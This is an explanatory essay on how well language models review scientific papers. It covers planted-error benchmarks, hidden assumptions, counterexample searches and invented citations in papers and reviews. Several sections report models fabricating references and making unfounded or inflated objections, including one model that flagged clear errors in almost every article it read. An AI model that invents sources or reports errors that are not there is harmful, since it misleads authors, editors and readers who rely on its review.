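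One weakness of model reviewers is limited knowledge of how a particular subfield works. Methods that look careless by general standards may be normal in a field for good reasons, which specialists seldom write down because their readers already know them. A model might, for example, call a sample of six animals too small when everyone in the field knows why six are enough. The objection sounds rigorous, and an editor from outside the field may well accept it.

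The models also lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files. The typical main manuscript was about 8,500 words long, not counting supplements or code. A reviewer that has lost track of a file will report that something is missing when it is there, or that two passages conflict when a third explains the difference. These mistakes are at least easy to correct, because the author can answer with a page number.

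Inflated minor points are harder to deal with, because the point itself may be true. A review may present a missing detail about a software setting as a threat to the paper's conclusions, and the author cannot tell from the tone which objections would actually undermine the paper. Limiting the number of points seems to help. On a benchmark that automatically applies the scientists' criteria, the team's own public reviewing service raised 4.7 points per paper, and 95.5% of them were rated correct, significant and well supported. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored 59.8% with 11.1 points per paper, and OpenAIReview scored 57.6% with 18.6. However, the services differ in other ways, and the researchers were testing their own product on their own benchmark.

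### Verdicts from authors and editors

The people who receive reviews complain of the same fault. The organisers of the 2026 AAAI conference surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members about its human and AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues report that the 5,834 responses on the whole favoured the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. But respondents found the AI reviews too long and poor at separating important problems from unimportant ones. According to Li, the three weaknesses they ranked highest were weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity.

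The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors did not have to answer those reviews point by point, and they may well judge a reviewer more favorably when it cannot reject their paper. The conference also used a multi-stage system, so its popularity is weaker evidence in favor of reviews from a single prompt to a single model.

Authors sometimes prefer human reviews to AI reviews. Li cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

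Comparisons at journals have also had mixed results. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points of substance than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal and had two editors grade human and AI reviews of them without being told which was which. The editors gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher marks than the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. These results may not conflict, although King and Worthington present them that way, because Rajakumar and colleagues examined what the reviews contained, while Zancanaro and colleagues measured how good they seemed to editors. A clear, balanced and complete-looking report can score well on most criteria and still make fewer distinct points than a rambling one by a specialist.

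In a small early study, *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had one experienced editor grade 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions to the *BMJ* on a standard questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The AI reviews averaged higher than the human ones for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), comments on writing and presentation (3.72 against 1.80), and constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. If these models could already outscore a leading medical journal's referees on this questionnaire, a high score on it can't show that a reviewer catches what is wrong with a paper.

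### How many planted errors people find

Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors long before anyone tested models this way. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment that contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, those who recommended revision 30%, and the few who recommended acceptance 17%.

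In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted by the *BMJ* and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two.

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. In a trial published in 2004, *BMJ* reviewers read three papers, each with nine major planted errors and some minor ones. On the paper that followed the training, the trained groups found about three of the major errors and the untrained group found about two. In a fuller analysis published in 2008, *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper.

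In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended this test to 15 language models. The human reviewers in the 2008 study found about 27% of the errors, while the models found between 53% and 96%, according to *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek Interia. Because the models might have memorised the old papers, the team added a second set made from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on the first set, found 99% of the errors in the newer set.

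These rates are far above the 12% to 81% that commercial models reached on the astrophysics and machine-learning preprints. The models are newer, which probably explains some of the gap, but the errors also differ. They are standard faults of clinical trials, such as biased allocation of patients to groups or missing ethical approval, and a model can look for them by checking a report against what trial reports should contain. Noticing that 4 minutes has become 6 in one sentence of a physics paper takes a different kind of reading. The study is therefore good evidence that current models can screen trial reports for familiar faults, but weak evidence about how well they find errors that a standard checklist wouldn't include.

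The percentages also make the comparison with people look more even than it is. The human reviewers worked about two decades ago and did not know that the papers contained planted errors. According to Гоменюк (2026), in the Russian science magazine article *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the AI reviews, and an Anthropic model came first, though the graders used a fixed answer key and did not know which model had written each review.

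### Advice and certification

Human reviewers miss most of the errors in a paper, so a model can outperform them even if it misses most errors too. The Harvard comparison didn't measure missed errors, because King and Worthington had no list of the manuscripts' errors. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model in the same series as the model that won that comparison, found only 37% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers when asked for an ordinary referee report.

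For advice to an author, this may not matter much. Every good comment improves the draft, the author can ignore the bad ones, and an error that the review misses leaves the author no worse off than before. It makes sense to judge such a review by what it contains, as King and Worthington and Kim and colleagues did. (Even so, King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the advice ended up with better papers.)

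Certifying that a paper is sound depends on what the review leaves out. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any given major error, roughly the rate in the medical trials, and that the chances are independent. If a paper has ten major errors, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97,

or 97%. If it has only one, the chance is 30%. Such a reviewer will almost always find something wrong with a terrible paper, which fits the results of Baxt and colleagues, where most reviewers recommended rejection although they had missed most of the errors. But a good paper with a single fatal flaw will usually get through. A reviewer twice as likely to notice each error would still miss the lone flaw 40% of the time.

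Turner makes a similar distinction. Turner now thinks an earlier proposal to leave judgments of novelty and feasibility to people may have been too conservative when the aim is to help authors improve their papers. But Turner thinks that deciding what a journal should publish still requires an editor who is accountable for the choice.

In practice the two jobs overlap, because journals usually require authors to answer every point in a review before the editor decides. Authors therefore have to spend time even on the weak comments, and Li describes one AI review with more than 30 bullet points. Li found no study that measured how AI reviews work under this requirement.

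## Hidden assumptions and missing controls

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even when its other statements are all accurate and consistent. This happens when the conclusion depends on a false hidden assumption. A hidden assumption is a premise that the conclusion needs but the paper does not state or test. All papers have them, and most are harmless. For example, a chemist who reports a temperature assumes that the thermometer worked, and referees don't expect the paper to discuss it. The hidden assumptions that matter are those that might well be false and whose falsity would make the conclusion fail.

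A missing control leaves a hidden assumption untested. A control is a comparison that rules out another explanation for a result. Suppose mice injected with a drug move less than mice left alone. Concluding that the drug slows mice down assumes that the injection itself does not. A third group, injected with salt water, would test that assumption. Without this group, the paper may describe the experiment completely and truthfully and still not support its conclusion.

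### Two hundred cells from four mice

Statistical methods also bring in hidden assumptions. For example, a study might measure 50 cells from each of 4 mice and treat the 200 cells as independent. The standard error of the average (roughly, how far it is likely to be from the true value) would then be σ/√200, where σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement. But cells from one mouse share its genes, age and diet, so they tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between two cells from the same mouse is 0.5, half of the variation comes from differences between mice.

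The variance of an average depends on the variance of each measurement and on how strongly the measurements correlate. An independent cell would contribute 1 unit. Here each cell has 49 companions from the same mouse and contributes an extra 0.5 for each of them. Statisticians call the total the design effect:

1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5.

The variance of the average is therefore 25.5 times the value used in the study. The 200 cells contain about as much information as 200/25.5 ≈ 8 independent cells, and the true standard error is √25.5 ≈ 5 times the reported one.

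An error of this size can easily produce a false positive. Suppose the researchers compare four treated mice with four untreated ones, again with 50 cells from each, and the treatment has no effect. A standard test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which should happen by chance 5% of the time. But the reported standard error is about five times too small, so the real threshold is only about 0.39 true standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference that large about 70% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 3.45 and a false positive about 29% of the time.

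A reviewer who checks the arithmetic in this paper will find nothing wrong. Four times 50 is 200, the standard error follows from the standard deviation and the sample size, and the p-value follows from the standard error. A reviewer will find the mistake only if they know that cells from the same mouse are alike and ask whether the analysis allowed for it. The manuscript may not contain enough information to estimate the correlation, because that requires a record of which cell came from which mouse, which is more likely to be in a data file.

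### Why an absence is harder to find than a contradiction

A patient reader can find a contradiction between two passages by comparing them, even without knowing the subject. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes a planted error of this kind. Machine learning researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on another, because a model can do well on examples it has seen without having learned anything general. In the altered paper, a sentence that described separate parts now reads "we train and evaluate on the same split", but the section on the experimental setup still describes separate parts.

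If researchers tested a model on its training data and described this consistently throughout the paper, there would be no contradiction for the reviewer to find. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to know why test data must be separate, and nothing in the text would prompt it to consider this.

Looking for hidden assumptions is more open-ended than comparing a paper's sentences with each other, because there is no limit to what a paper leaves out. A report that listed every unstated premise would be useless, so the reviewer has to pick the few that matter in the field. This requires knowing the subfield's conventions, and thin knowledge of them is a recurring weakness of model reviewers.

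Finding hidden assumptions and missing controls is much easier once a field has written its assumptions down, as medical researchers have in their checklists for clinical trials. These checklists probably contributed to the high detection rates on trial reports. Гоменюк reports rates of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna, with average reviewing times from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across the models. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the setup is little like ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where no comparable list covers most experiments.

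The mistake with the mice is called pseudoreplication. Statistics textbooks warn against it, so a current model may well catch it. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which several leading models received only a published paper on recognising gestures for drone rescue operations. Every model concluded that the evaluation was flawed because the training and test data were not independent, and attributed the reported performance to this. The case involves only one paper and a type of flaw that is very well known in machine learning, but it shows that a model can find a hidden assumption from the text alone.

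### Tests with missing information and plausible errors

Models have more trouble noticing missing information than mistakes in the text. Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, some by inserting mistakes and some by deleting information. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions.

Deleted information differs somewhat from a hidden assumption, because the original researchers may have done everything right. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript often can't tell whether a missing control was never run or just not reported. Гоменюк similarly writes of the trial reports that an error in an article does not mean the study itself is fundamentally flawed. A review of the mouse study would therefore do better to ask how the analysis dealt with cells from the same animal than to declare the result invalid. The author can answer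 in a sentence if the analysis was right.

Few benchmarks cover hidden assumptions or missing controls. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls out of their test because specialists may disagree about whether an experiment needed another control.

*SciReview*, a benchmark from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, avoids part of the problem by having experts write the errors. Each test starts with a research text by an expert. A specialist in the field then adds a few conceptual errors that are plausible in context but have serious consequences, and explains why each is wrong. The rules exclude errors that a reader could find by looking up a fact or that break the text's internal coherence. Finding the errors therefore requires understanding why the reasoning fails, whereas contradictions planted in a text can be found by comparing passages.

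GPT-5.4 found the most errors, an average of 62%. But no model found all the errors in more than one text, so a researcher who relied on any one of the three would nearly always have kept at least one serious misconception.

The benchmark also has a stricter scoring rule that disqualifies a whole run for a single false alarm. This rule lowered GPT-5.4's score from 62% to 10%. If the model found about the same share of errors in runs with and without false alarms, only about one run in six had no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%, and the experts rated its reviews highest for overall quality. Yet it found the fewest planted errors of the three commercial models in Zubeldia and colleagues' preprints. A ranking of models by how well they find arithmetic slips and flipped signs may therefore not hold for conceptual errors, or for readers who want few false alarms.

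The strict rule suits an editor from outside the field, who can't tell right objections from wrong ones, better than it suits an author with a week to revise a draft.

Hamroun tested whether models could detect methodological and statistical flaws in a harder setting, using 200 articles published in 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals in general science, the life sciences and clinical medicine. Four models, two proprietary and two with publicly downloadable weights, reviewed each article as published and again with one planted flaw specific to its field. Detection rates ranged from 17.0% for the worst model to 60.5% for the best.

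Each altered article had only one planted flaw, so these rates directly measure the case that matters most for certification, an otherwise good paper with a single serious fault. Even the best model would have let about two in five such papers through without mentioning the flaw. However, not all the flaws were hidden assumptions, and some may have left a visible inconsistency in the text.

A related approach tests whether a model can name a study's limitations, which are often hidden assumptions that a critic has put into words. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, built LimitGen, a benchmark for papers about AI. For one part, they altered high-quality papers in controlled ways to introduce limitations, so each paper has a known answer, but the limitations are artificial. The other part uses real limitations that people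 had pointed out. This is more realistic, though a model may name a genuine limitation that no human wrote down.

Xu and colleagues also let the models retrieve related research, and found that this improved their ability to identify limitations and made their feedback more concrete. That makes sense for faults of omission, because a reader can often see that an experiment lacks a standard comparison only by knowing what similar studies compared. A model that doesn't have this knowledge can get it from the retrieved papers.

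### Whether harshness towards a published paper is an error

Hamroun's models found the planted flaws inconsistently but usually criticised the articles. Of their 800 reviews of the articles as published, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Three of the four models were severe and one was mild. One model made these recommendations for all 200 articles and another for only 35 (17.5%), so the other two must have averaged 92.5%.

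Hamroun treats the models' severity as a failure of specificity, the share of sound papers that a test passes. That is right only if the published articles were sound. They had passed review at demanding journals, and the models reviewed the final versions, after any revisions the referees had asked for. A recommendation of major revision therefore conflicts with the journal's decision to publish the finished text.

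But the journal could be wrong. Human referees miss most planted errors, and published work contains real ones. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, says that mathematicians are used to finding mistakes in published papers and books, from a missing hypothesis to a theorem that is false as stated. A missing hypothesis is the simplest kind of hidden assumption, a condition that the theorem needs but its statement leaves out. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and the mistakes in all five turned out to be real. In one of these, a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found an error in the proof of a theorem, in a calculation that Castillo-Ramirez had long had doubts about.

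The reasons in a review are better evidence than its verdict. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test in which three downloadable models read full articles from eight MDPI journals and answered whether each had "clear errors". All three answered yes for most of the articles. Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B reported them in over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about. These models' error reports were mostly unfounded, though the models are weaker than the leading commercial ones.

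Severity also varies too much between models to be explained by the papers, so a harsh verdict from a chatbot may reflect the chatbot more than the paper. Hamroun's harshest and mildest models disagreed on 82.5% of the articles. If each article has a right verdict, at least one of the two models was wrong on at least 41% of the articles. The older OpenAI models in the experiment Verma describes were instead far too lenient.

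Whatever the quality of the published articles, a model that condemns all of them can't condemn the versions with planted flaws any more often, so its verdict contains no information about which papers are flawed. An editor would have to ignore the recommendation and read the objections.

### Searching for a counterexample

Models seem to be much better at finding hidden assumptions in mathematics when asked to refute a specific statement. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large search of this kind in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

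A counterexample is a case that meets all of a theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. For example, the statement that every continuous function on an interval has a largest value is false. The function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is continuous but has no largest value, because it gets closer and closer to 1 without reaching it. The statement holds only if the interval includes its endpoints. The counterexample proves that a condition is missing and strongly suggests which one.

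The table gives the share of papers in each category.

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.90% | 21.90% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

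Nearly two-thirds of the earlier papers had a main theorem that was false as written, but in most cases the repair was easy or the intended meaning was obvious. Only about 6% had a major error. These papers are preprints in a different field from Hamroun's articles, so the percentages don't apply to those articles. Still, if most mistakes are this minor, a reviewer could be right that most papers contain one but wrong to recommend major revision for most of them.

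The share of papers with major errors fell by about three-quarters from August 2026. Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in this period, and colleagues have told Gehrunger that they now check drafts this way before posting them. Another explanation is that the reviewing model missed more errors, since more of the recent papers contain parts written by AI and a model may be worse at spotting mistakes in reasoning that a model produced.

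The fall in major errors also depends on small numbers. The later group had two papers with major errors, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. The rise in papers without any counterexample, from 234 of 656 to 83 of 137, is much stronger evidence that something changed.

The task is easier for the model than an ordinary review. The model has one precise statement to attack instead of a whole paper to assess, and it doesn't have to write a summary or a list of strengths. Most importantly, its success can be checked. Anyone with the right training can test whether a proposed counterexample meets the stated conditions and breaks the conclusion, whereas a vague worry that a theorem may need another condition is hard to evaluate. A mistaken counterexample is therefore much easier to weed out than an unfounded demand for another control.

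*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* proposes using models for the narrow task of checking manuscripts for critical errors, because full AI-written reviews could encourage irresponsible use and deliberate manipulation. In its tests on papers withdrawn from arXiv, OpenAI's o3 performed best among the reasoning models available in mid-2025.

However, a failed search for a counterexample proves little. The theorem may be false in a way the model did not think of, and nobody knows how many of the 793 papers contain errors that the search missed, so the results give no detection rate. The search also doesn't test the proof. A paper with an invalid proof of a true theorem would pass, because the theorem has no counterexample.

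Experimental sciences have no exact equivalent, because refuting a claim about mice generally requires experiments on more mice. But a reviewer can sometimes refute the analysis with simulated data. For the study of 200 cells, a short program could generate measurements in which the treatment has no effect but the mice differ from one another, then apply the paper's own test thousands of times. The test would report a significant effect in roughly 70% of the runs instead of 5%. That result is much harder to dismiss than a comment that the cells are not independent. A model with a code interpreter could write this program quickly, but only if it had first considered which cells came from which mouse.

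## Citations that do not exist or do not support the claim

Many of a paper's claims rest on earlier work that the manuscript cites but does not contain. A citation can fail in three ways. The cited work may not exist, the reference may give the wrong authors, title or year for a real work, or the reference may be correct but the work may not support the sentence that cites it.

Each fault needs a different check. The checker has to search a bibliographic database such as Crossref or Semantic Scholar to find out whether a work exists, and compare the reference with the database's record, field by field, to see whether it describes the work correctly. Software can do much of both jobs, but someone has to read the work, or at least the relevant part, to find out whether it supports the claim.

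Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *GhostCite* a NeurIPS 2025 paper that cites an article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. They searched the main databases and found no such article. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, includes a less clear case, in which a reference gives the title and conference of a real paper but all the listed authors are wrong. The people listed are prominent in the field, so the reference looks right even to a specialist. The audit counts this reference as invented, but another audit might count it as a real paper cited incorrectly, so counts from different audits don't always measure the same thing.

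A correct reference can also do harm if the citing work omits the limits of the original finding. A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, note that the letter has been cited more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citing works mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. A database lookup would not flag any of these citations, because the letter exists and the reference to it is correct.

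### Judging a citation from memory

A single-model reviewer without tools cannot do any of these checks. It has only the text of the reference and what it retains from training, so it can only judge whether the reference looks familiar and fits the sentence. Invented references tend to fit well because models combine real author names, a plausible title and a well-known journal or conference. A genuine article from a small journal may look no more familiar than an invented one, and a paper published after the model's training ended can't look familiar at all.

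In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to list references in 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid. The invalid share was 28% for references dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025, and the titles that recurred were famous. Models therefore seem to cite old and famous papers most reliably, but those citations least need checking.

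The same models then judged 50 real and 50 invalid references, one at a time. On average they accepted 15 of the real references and rejected 23 of the invalid ones, for 38 correct answers. Random guessing would give about 50. The only model to do better than that got 56 right, but it rejected 44 of the real references along with all the invalid ones. All the models had web search switched on, so poor memory can't be the whole explanation.

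These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the somewhat later GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with real references. In one test, it caught many of the invented references but also flagged nearly half of the genuine ones, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

### Altered claims about real papers

Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether reviewers notice when a real source does not support a claim. They created 45 citation errors in each field by changing what a sentence attributes to the cited work, without changing the reference.

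One astrophysics paper cites searches for neutrinos from dwarf galaxies and states that they can put competitive limits on dark matter annihilation "for several leptonic channels". The altered copy leaves out the quoted words, so the limits seem to apply to every kind of annihilation. A reader would probably have to open the cited work to see that the altered claim is too broad. Another paper describes an energy of about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts as the upper limit for cosmic-ray protons, and the altered copy calls it the lower limit. A specialist could reject that without looking anything up, because the limit is a standard result.

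The table shows the percentage of planted citation errors that each reviewer found. Claude Code is the coding agent with access to arXiv. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which splits the review among models from three companies and has to download cited papers.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| | 978 lines | 18.2 | 57.8 |
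| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| | 978 lines | 20.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| | 978 lines | 11.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Code | 978 lines | 26.7 | 60.0 |
| Skepthical | Built in | 46.7 | 53.3 |

In astrophysics, no single model in this comparison found more than about 22% of the errors, although GPT-5.5 found 29% with the 471-word prompt. Ten reviewers, including the agents, found on average 9% of the subtle citation errors and 24% of the blatant ones, such as reversed conclusions.

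Claude Code never opened a cited astrophysics paper, so it too was working from memory. Skepthical checks cited papers as a fixed step. One of its models picks the most important statements that depend on a citation, one for every 10,000 characters of text and ten at most. The system downloads the cited papers from arXiv, and another model is told to compare each statement with the paper it cites and use nothing else. A second pass can add as many as three statements that look suspicious.

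This leaves most of the citations in a typical paper unchecked, and Skepthical's main failure was that it never selected the altered claim. The citation section of its reviews identified only 11 of the 45 errors in astrophysics. Another 10 turned up elsewhere in the reviews, presumably because one of its other models had noticed them in the manuscript. So the 46.7% overstates what retrieval contributed by itself. (Claude did this attribution in a single pass, and nobody has tested the system with retrieval removed.)

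Forced retrieval brought no advantage on the machine-learning papers. Two single models with the long prompt found 57.8% of the errors, and the gap between them and Skepthical is well within the margin of error. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to the models' familiarity with the cited works. The 15 papers were too new to be in any model's training data, but many of the works they cite were old enough to be included.

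To test the explanation, they had Claude sort the errors by whether a reader who knows the field could reject the claim without opening the cited paper. In machine learning 14 of the 45 were of this kind, compared with 4 in astrophysics. With the long prompt, the three single models together found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. If the machine-learning errors had come in the same mix as the astrophysics ones, the rate would still have been 39.6%. The mix therefore accounts for

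(47.4 − 39.6) / (47.4 − 16.7) ≈ 0.25,

or about a quarter of the difference. The rest came from higher detection of every kind of error, even of those that seemed to require the cited paper, so the models probably do remember more of the machine-learning literature. Another possible reason is that a different model planted the errors in each field.

In a less familiar field, a review that raises no objection to the citations is therefore only weak evidence that they are sound. Every reference in this benchmark was real, so its detection rates do not measure how well models detect invented ones.

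### Invented references that passed review

The best-known cases come from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references. The company scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports that staff checked what the software flagged and confirmed 100 invented references. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), these were in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and each paper had three to five reviewers. GPTZero uses the analysis to promote its product, but it also published the references, so anyone can look them up.

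Researchers with no product to sell have found similar or higher rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology, and found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. These numbers are minimums, because the researchers followed up only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the ACL conferences, and they gave the papers' authors the benefit of the doubt.

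The problem continued in 2026, when the organisers of ACL found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks and rejected those papers. Human reviewers had caught many other cases earlier in the process.

In the *GhostCite* survey of 94 researchers, though, 76.7% of the reviewers did not check references thoroughly. The 12 reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed treated citations as a low priority and checked only a selection. Reviewers also had little encouragement to do more. Among the reviewer guidelines of six large conferences, only ICLR's explicitly encouraged looking up cited work, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports a claim. There are also more references to check than there used to be. Papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, averaged about 15 references in the 1980s and more than 80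 in 2024.

Invented references are also hard to spot because most affected papers have only one or two among dozens of real ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of biomedical articles that found an exception, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented.

### How common they are

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate, based on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match a database because of typing errors or gaps in coverage, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT, rather than trying to identify which references were invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv,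 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 in these four collections alone.

Journals removed few of the invented references in preprints. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

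An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found much lower figures for the same biomedical archive. According to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 (about 0.2%) in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In each of Zhao and colleagues' collections, the share of papers with an invented reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, roughly ten times the audit's 2025 share.

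The methods explain at least some of this gap. The *Lancet* audit tested only references with a standard identifier, so it must have missed many invented references without one. It counted a reference as invented only if the identifier led to a different work and the title could not be found anywhere. Zhao and colleagues' method would catch invented references without identifiers, but it would also count real references whose titles have become harder to match since 2023 for other reasons. Both studies show a steep rise, which is better established than either study's estimate of the level.

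Attempts to measure how many references are bad can greatly overstate the problem. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in AI survey papers were bad. The paper's later check against the source files of 50 surveys put the rate of invented references at about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

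Not every untraceable reference was written by a language model. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers at eight computer science conferences from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. The earlier period began well before ChatGPT was released. Authors also copy references from one another. One faulty reference to AugMix, a machine-learning method, appeared in 16 papers.

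### Lookup tools and their false alarms

A database lookup catches most invented references. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents, after checking by hand and finding that 33 were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
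| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, missed one faulty reference but flagged half of the good ones. Common causes of error were garbled text from PDFs and gaps in the databases.

False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, because a third of the test references were faulty, while very few references in ordinary papers are. Suppose 0.39% of references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, and RefChecker performs as it did here. Among 1,000 references, it would catch about 4 invented ones and flag about 505 good ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Even a much better tool would need someone to check its flags. The Decoder reports 97.2% accuracy for CiteAudit, a newer open-source system that searches the web and several databases. If it therefore flagged 2.8% of good references, it would raise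 about seven false alarms for every invented reference.

The number of flags in a paper helps to distinguish invented references from extraction errors, which rarely occur four times in the same paper. Of the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers in which Sakai and colleagues' software flagged a single reference, only 5% contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more flags.

Conferences therefore have people confirm what the software flags. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR looked up the references of every submission in several databases and on the web, and at least three people examined a flagged paper before the chairs rejected it. Some false alarms came from foreign titles that authors had translated into English. GPTZero has announced a partnership with EMNLP in which its detector checks every reference in every submission and the programme committee verifies the flagged ones.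 Xu and colleagues needed 16 assistants and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were invalid.

A tool that only tests whether an identifier resolves to a record would miss many invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes NeurIPS references that use genuine arXiv numbers belonging to unrelated papers, and "Frankenstein" references that combine parts of several real ones. The tool therefore has to compare the record it finds with the reference. None of these lookups tests whether the cited work supports the claim, so all of them would pass the citation that dropped the qualifier about dark matter and the 1,700 citations of the opioid letter.

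### Invented sources in the reviews

Reviews also cite sources, for instance to argue that a result is not new or that the paper leaves out a standard comparison. A single-model reviewer without web search writes these references from memory, as it would a bibliography.

No one seems to have published a rate for invented sources in the reviews that journals and conferences now receive. The closest evidence comes from experiments that prompted models directly for references. Zhao and colleagues summarise studies from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references were invented. Models reproduce references to famous papers most reliably, so a review that mentions two famous papers should have a lower rate, but a reviewer who disputes a paper's novelty usually needs to cite recent, specialised work. By contrast, King and Worthington found no invented sources in reviews by a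 model that had to search the web. The rate in the reviews authors receive therefore probably depends heavily on whether the model searched.

*HalluPeer* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting false statements in reviews. It does not provide the missing rate, because its false statements are planted and concern the submitted paper rather than outside sources.

Conferences check citations less closely in reviews than in papers. ICLR forbids false claims in both, but in 2026 it looked up references only for submissions. The reviews went through two detectors of AI-written text, which can't determine whether a cited source exists.

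Citations in reviews would also be harder to look up, because a reviewer often gives only a surname and a year. An author can search for hours without being able to prove that "Chen et al., 2024" does not exist. It is quicker to ask the editor for a title and a link before revising the paper to address the citation.

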